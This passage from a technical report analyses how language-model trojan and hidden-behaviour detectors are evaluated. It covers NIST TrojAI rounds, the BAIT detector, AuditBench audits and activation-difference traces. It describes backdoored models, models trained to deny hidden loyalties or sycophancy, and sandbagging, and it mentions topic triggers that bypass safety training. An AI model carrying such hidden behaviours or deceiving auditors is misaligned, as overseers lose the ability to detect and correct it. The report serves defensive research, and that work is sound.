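If four teams each made 100 such tries, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 1 in 9,000, so luck alone is a poor explanation for four perfect scores.

The scores are still compatible with detectors that are only moderately good. If a detector with a threshold has a true accuracy of *a*, its chance of classifying all 12 models correctly is *a*<sup>12</sup>, which is 5% when *a* is 0.78. A perfect result is therefore consistent, at the one-sided 95% level, with a true accuracy of 78%, at which the detector misclassifies more than one model in five.

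A perfect ROC-AUC is weaker evidence than 12 correct answers, because a detector can score every trojaned model above every clean one without having a threshold that a buyer could use. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each group, a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.78 would rank six trojaned and six clean models perfectly 5% of the time. A team that submitted 14 independent versions of such a detector would have about an even chance of at least one perfect score.

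The table shows how quickly this uncertainty shrinks in larger test sets, assuming that half the models have trojans.

| Test models | Chance that a random ranking is perfect | Standard error of ROC-AUC at chance | Lowest true accuracy compatible with all answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 924 | 0.17 | 78% |
| 24 | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.12 | 88% |
| 48 | 1 in 32 trillion | 0.08 | 94% |
| 136 | practically zero | 0.05 | 98% |

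Scores below 1.0 are harder to interpret. On 12 models, a ROC-AUC of 0.8 is less than two standard errors above chance, so an evaluator could not tell whether a detector with that score was useful. With so few models, an evaluator also cannot rank four teams that all have perfect scores.

Twelve models also could not cover all the ways NIST had planted its trojans. It used four learning rates, two shares of poisoned data, two batch sizes, five lengths of training, two methods of fine-tuning and two rules for placing the trojan's reply. These settings allow 320 combinations, not counting the different trigger phrases and replies. Reese and colleagues left the round out of their sensitivity analysis because it had too few models for the number of settings. As described earlier, one detector with a perfect score fell to about chance on models with weaker triggers.

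### Searching for the reply instead of the trigger

The April trojans were easy to find because of how NIST had trained them. Each trojaned model learned to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed reply, and these words appeared so often in training that the model tended to complete them even in ordinary use. Reese and colleagues cite the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". After the word "mercury", the model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", a sequence it had rarely encountered before fine-tuning.

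BAIT (Backdoor Scanning by Inverting Attack Target), a detector from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, exploits the same weakness in the reply. It searches for the output that the attacker wants, rather than for the input that sets off the trojan, as trigger inversion does.

This makes the search much smaller. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes, there are about 6 × 10<sup>44</sup> possible triggers of ten tokens. A trigger-inversion program also does not know which reply to aim for. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that the quantity such programs try to minimise swings erratically in language models, which prevents the search from settling on an answer. BAIT can start with each of the 30,000 tokens in turn and let the model supply the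 rest of the reply:

1. It takes a set of ordinary prompts and adds the same candidate token to the end of each.
2. It averages, across the prompts, the probability that the model gives to every possible next token.
3. It keeps the few most likely tokens, adds them to the sequence and repeats the process.
4. It drops sequences when the model's uncertainty about the next token suggests that they are unpromising.
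5. It flags the model as trojaned if a sequence scores above 0.9.

For *N* prompts *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>N</sub> and a partial reply *s*, the average probability of the next token *t* is

$$\bar p(t\mid s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(t\mid x_i,s)$$

BAIT's developers planted replies such as "Michael! He is the best!" in their own test models. If BAIT adds "Michael" to prompts about cooking, tax and football, a clean model should continue differently each time. A model trojaned with this reply tends to continue with the same praise, even though none of the prompts contains the trigger. The developers prove, under certain assumptions about the poisoned training, that the probability of each further token in the reply stays above a lower bound.

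BAIT had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on both the original and a revised version of the April round. Its developers say they built it during the original version and that it got a perfect score on the revised version at the first attempt, without tuning. The concern about 100 tries does not apply to a single attempt. If the revised version also had six trojaned and six clean test models, a random ranking would have had one chance in 924 of a perfect score. Having only 12 models would still limit the precision of the result, and any models shared by the two versions would make it less independent.

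The developers also report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for five other search methods. Only 12 of the models came from TrojAI. The developers fine-tuned 110 open models themselves, varying the training settings and trojaning about half, and made the other three through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Since they chose the attacks for 113 of the 125 models, this average is not a score on sequestered models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* gives the same two averages for BAIT's evaluation but reports 153 models, perhaps from a different version of the evaluation.

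The evaluation included triggers split between the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the user's message. Neither part works alone, which makes the trigger harder to find by searching inputs, but this should affect BAIT less as long as the reply is fixed.

Clean models can have fixed replies too. A company might train its chatbot to end every conversation with the same sentence, or to refuse certain requests in the same words. BAIT could find such a sequence and give it a high score. To measure how often this happens, a hidden test would need to include clean models with harmless stock phrases.

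### The October 2024 round

The evaluators responded to the easy April trojans by making the trojaned model change the content of its answer instead of reciting a set text. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase. The evaluators used a Llama model to write poisoned answers to a public collection of instructions. In one example, the trojaned model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a fictional product related to the question. In testing, it wrote advertisements that were not in its training data.

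The October 2024 round appears to have used trojans of this kind. NIST describes the round's models as instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned to follow requests. There were 11 reference models and 136 test models. No detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6, and Reese and colleagues report cross-entropies above 1.0.

The 136 test models are enough to measure this failure fairly precisely. If half had trojans, 0.6 is only two standard errors above chance, so the best of many useless detectors could easily score close to it. A detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.7 would score below 0.6 only about once in 80 tries, compared with about once in four on a test set of 12. The cross-entropies show that the detectors were also overconfident, because a program that guesses at random and assigns 84% probability to each guess has a cross-entropy of 1.0.

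A shortage of reference models does not explain the change from April, when teams had at most 12. Larger models do not seem to explain it either. The files for the 147 October models average 2.2 gigabytes, about a sixth of the average for the 24 April models, so NIST either used smaller models or stored only part of each one.

The new kind of trojan is the most likely reason. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, BAIT assumes that the first token of the attacker's reply will consistently bring out the rest. This assumption fails if the model writes a different advertisement for every question. The two rounds may also have differed in base models and training settings, and nobody has reported a test that changes only the reply.

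It is unclear how BAIT itself did in October. Its developers write that it won "the two LLM rounds", but they may mean the two versions of the April round. If they mean April and October, BAIT won the October round with a ROC-AUC below 0.6.

An attacker could also make the trigger less predictable. Reese and colleagues describe a method by Grimes and colleagues that edits a model's weights so that a whole topic, such as computer science, acts as the trigger. The hidden behaviour can be as general as ignoring the model's safety training. A program that searches for a trigger phrase or a fixed reply would find little in such a model.

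Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. That judgement fits the October scores much better than April's perfect scores. NIST has since listed the October test models in a public catalogue, so showing that a detector works on this kind of trojan would now require a new hidden set.

When few reference models are available, a team can train several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then test statistically whether the students differ from it. The students should differ more if the model has a trojan, presumably because they learn its ordinary behaviour but not its response to the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe this as one of the programme's most successful methods in such cases, but the report does not give its score in either language-model round.

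### Getting more from each hidden model

TrojAI's separate October round on removing trojans shows another way to use a small hidden set. It had two reference models and 21 test models. NIST scored each submission by how much of the trojan it removed and how much of the model's general ability survived:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\mathrm{MMLU}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{MMLU}_{\text{before}}}$$

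ASR is the attack success rate, and MMLU is the test of general knowledge that NIST also used as an entry criterion. If a program lowers a trigger's success rate from 96% to 12% and the model's MMLU score from 0.60 to 0.54, its fidelity is 0.875 × 0.9, or about 0.79.

Each trojaned model gives a graded result based on many inputs, whereas a detector gives one probability per model. If fidelity varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 21 trojaned models has a standard error of about 0.04. This is fairly precise for models made in the same way, but the average does not cover other kinds of trojan or show whether a detector would have recognised these models as trojaned.

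### Audits for hidden behaviours

A model can have a hidden behaviour without having a trigger. In a blind audit, investigators receive a model and have to find out what someone has trained it to do. They describe the behaviour instead of giving a probability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is about audits for one such behaviour, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

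*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 language models for testing audit methods. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing too readily with the user, opposing AI regulation, or being secretly loyal to a country or bloc. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked directly.

They then built an investigator agent, a program that uses a language model to examine a target model on its own. The agent can use different sets of tools, so the researchers could compare how much each set helped. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the target. This makes sense for behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation, because a wider range of prompts is more likely to bring them out. It would probably help less with a trojan whose trigger is an arbitrary phrase, which varied prompts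 would almost never contain.

The results depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the target models. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic (machine-written) documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Training the models better not to confess made the audits harder still. A tool that succeeds on the easier models might therefore score higher in a benchmark that includes more of them, even if the behaviours were the same.

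The 56 models cover only 14 behaviours, with an average of four models each, so they are not 56 independent tests. The formula given earlier for several trojans in one network applies here. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and its success rate varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error is then about 9 points, compared with 7 for 56 unrelated models. If an evaluator kept four behaviours and their 16 models for a hidden test, the standard error would be about 17 points.

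Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, agent and evaluation framework, which lets other researchers compare tools on the same targets. But anyone who develops a tool with access to these models is in effect using them as reference models. The list of 14 behaviours is also public, so a developer could have an agent check each target for every behaviour on it. Even a random guess from the list would be right about 7% of the time.

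Withholding new models with the same 14 behaviours would show whether a tool had memorised the released models. To test whether the tool can find an unfamiliar behaviour, an evaluator would have to withhold some behaviours entirely. To test how well it copes with a different developer's methods, the evaluator would also have to withhold a training method, for example by releasing only models trained on synthetic documents and testing on models trained on demonstrations.

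An audit also needs clean models to measure false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so an agent that always reports something suspicious is always right that something is hidden. A buyer who audits an ordinary model needs to know how often the agent reports a hidden loyalty that does not exist.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Evaluators usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a small set of examples that all teach the same thing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this training leaves clearly readable traces in the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, which are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. A researcher finds these differences by giving both models the same text and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

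Simple averaging shows why such traces could be easy to read. Suppose that narrow training shifts one activation by the same small amount *s* on every text, including unrelated ones, and that the other differences between the two models vary randomly from text to text with standard deviation σ. Over *N* texts, the average difference is *s*, with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If the shift *s* is a tenth of σ, it would be undetectable in one text. Over 1,000 texts it would be about three standard errors from zero, and over 10,000 texts it would be ten. The researcher does not need to know the trigger or see the hidden behaviour, because the shift appears in ordinary text.

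In a real case, the behaviour might be one small part of long and varied training. The average difference between the original and the final model would then reflect everything the model had learned, such as a new writing style, a new language and better programming. The hidden behaviour might still leave a trace, but it would be much harder to detect. The comparison is impossible if the behaviour was present from the start or if the developer has not released an earlier version. A method that succeeds on purpose-built test models may therefore rely on a difference that a real buyer would not have.

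An experiment on the April 2024 models shows how much the evaluators' choices can affect such traces. For each trojan in 40 of the 209 models, TrojAI's evaluators gave the model prompts with and without the trigger and recorded the activations at the last token. They averaged the activations separately for prompts that set off the trojan and prompts that did not, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction *w*. This simple classifier, called a linear probe, gives a new prompt with activations *h* the score *w* · *h*.

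The evaluators also tested the probes against clean prompts that ended with the last word of the trigger, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising that word. They trained a probe at every layer of each model and took the best for each trojan. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993, meaning that a triggered prompt nearly always scored above a clean one. For most trojans, the scores levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers.

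The most important factor was where NIST had placed the trojan's reply in the training examples. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the reply came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. A benchmark that contained only the first placement would therefore make the probes look almost perfect. The learning rate, the share of poisoned data and the length of training had little effect. The published correlations imply that trojans with the second placement also tended to work less often, so an attacker who chose it to make a trojan harder to detect might have to accept a less reliable trigger.

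A buyer could not use these probes to detect trojans, because training them requires prompts that contain the trigger. But they do show that how evaluators write the training examples can make a trace easier or harder to read.

Mixing the planted examples with ordinary text does not guarantee a realistic test. In the April models, only 1% or 2% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, yet the trojans were easy to find because the poisoned examples repeated the same words. Evaluators could vary the wording and plant the behaviour during longer training that also teaches the model useful skills. They could also include control models with equally narrow but harmless fine-tuning, such as a chatbot trained to recommend its owner's products. If a detector flags these controls as often as it flags the trojaned models, it is detecting narrow fine-tuning rather than malicious behaviour.
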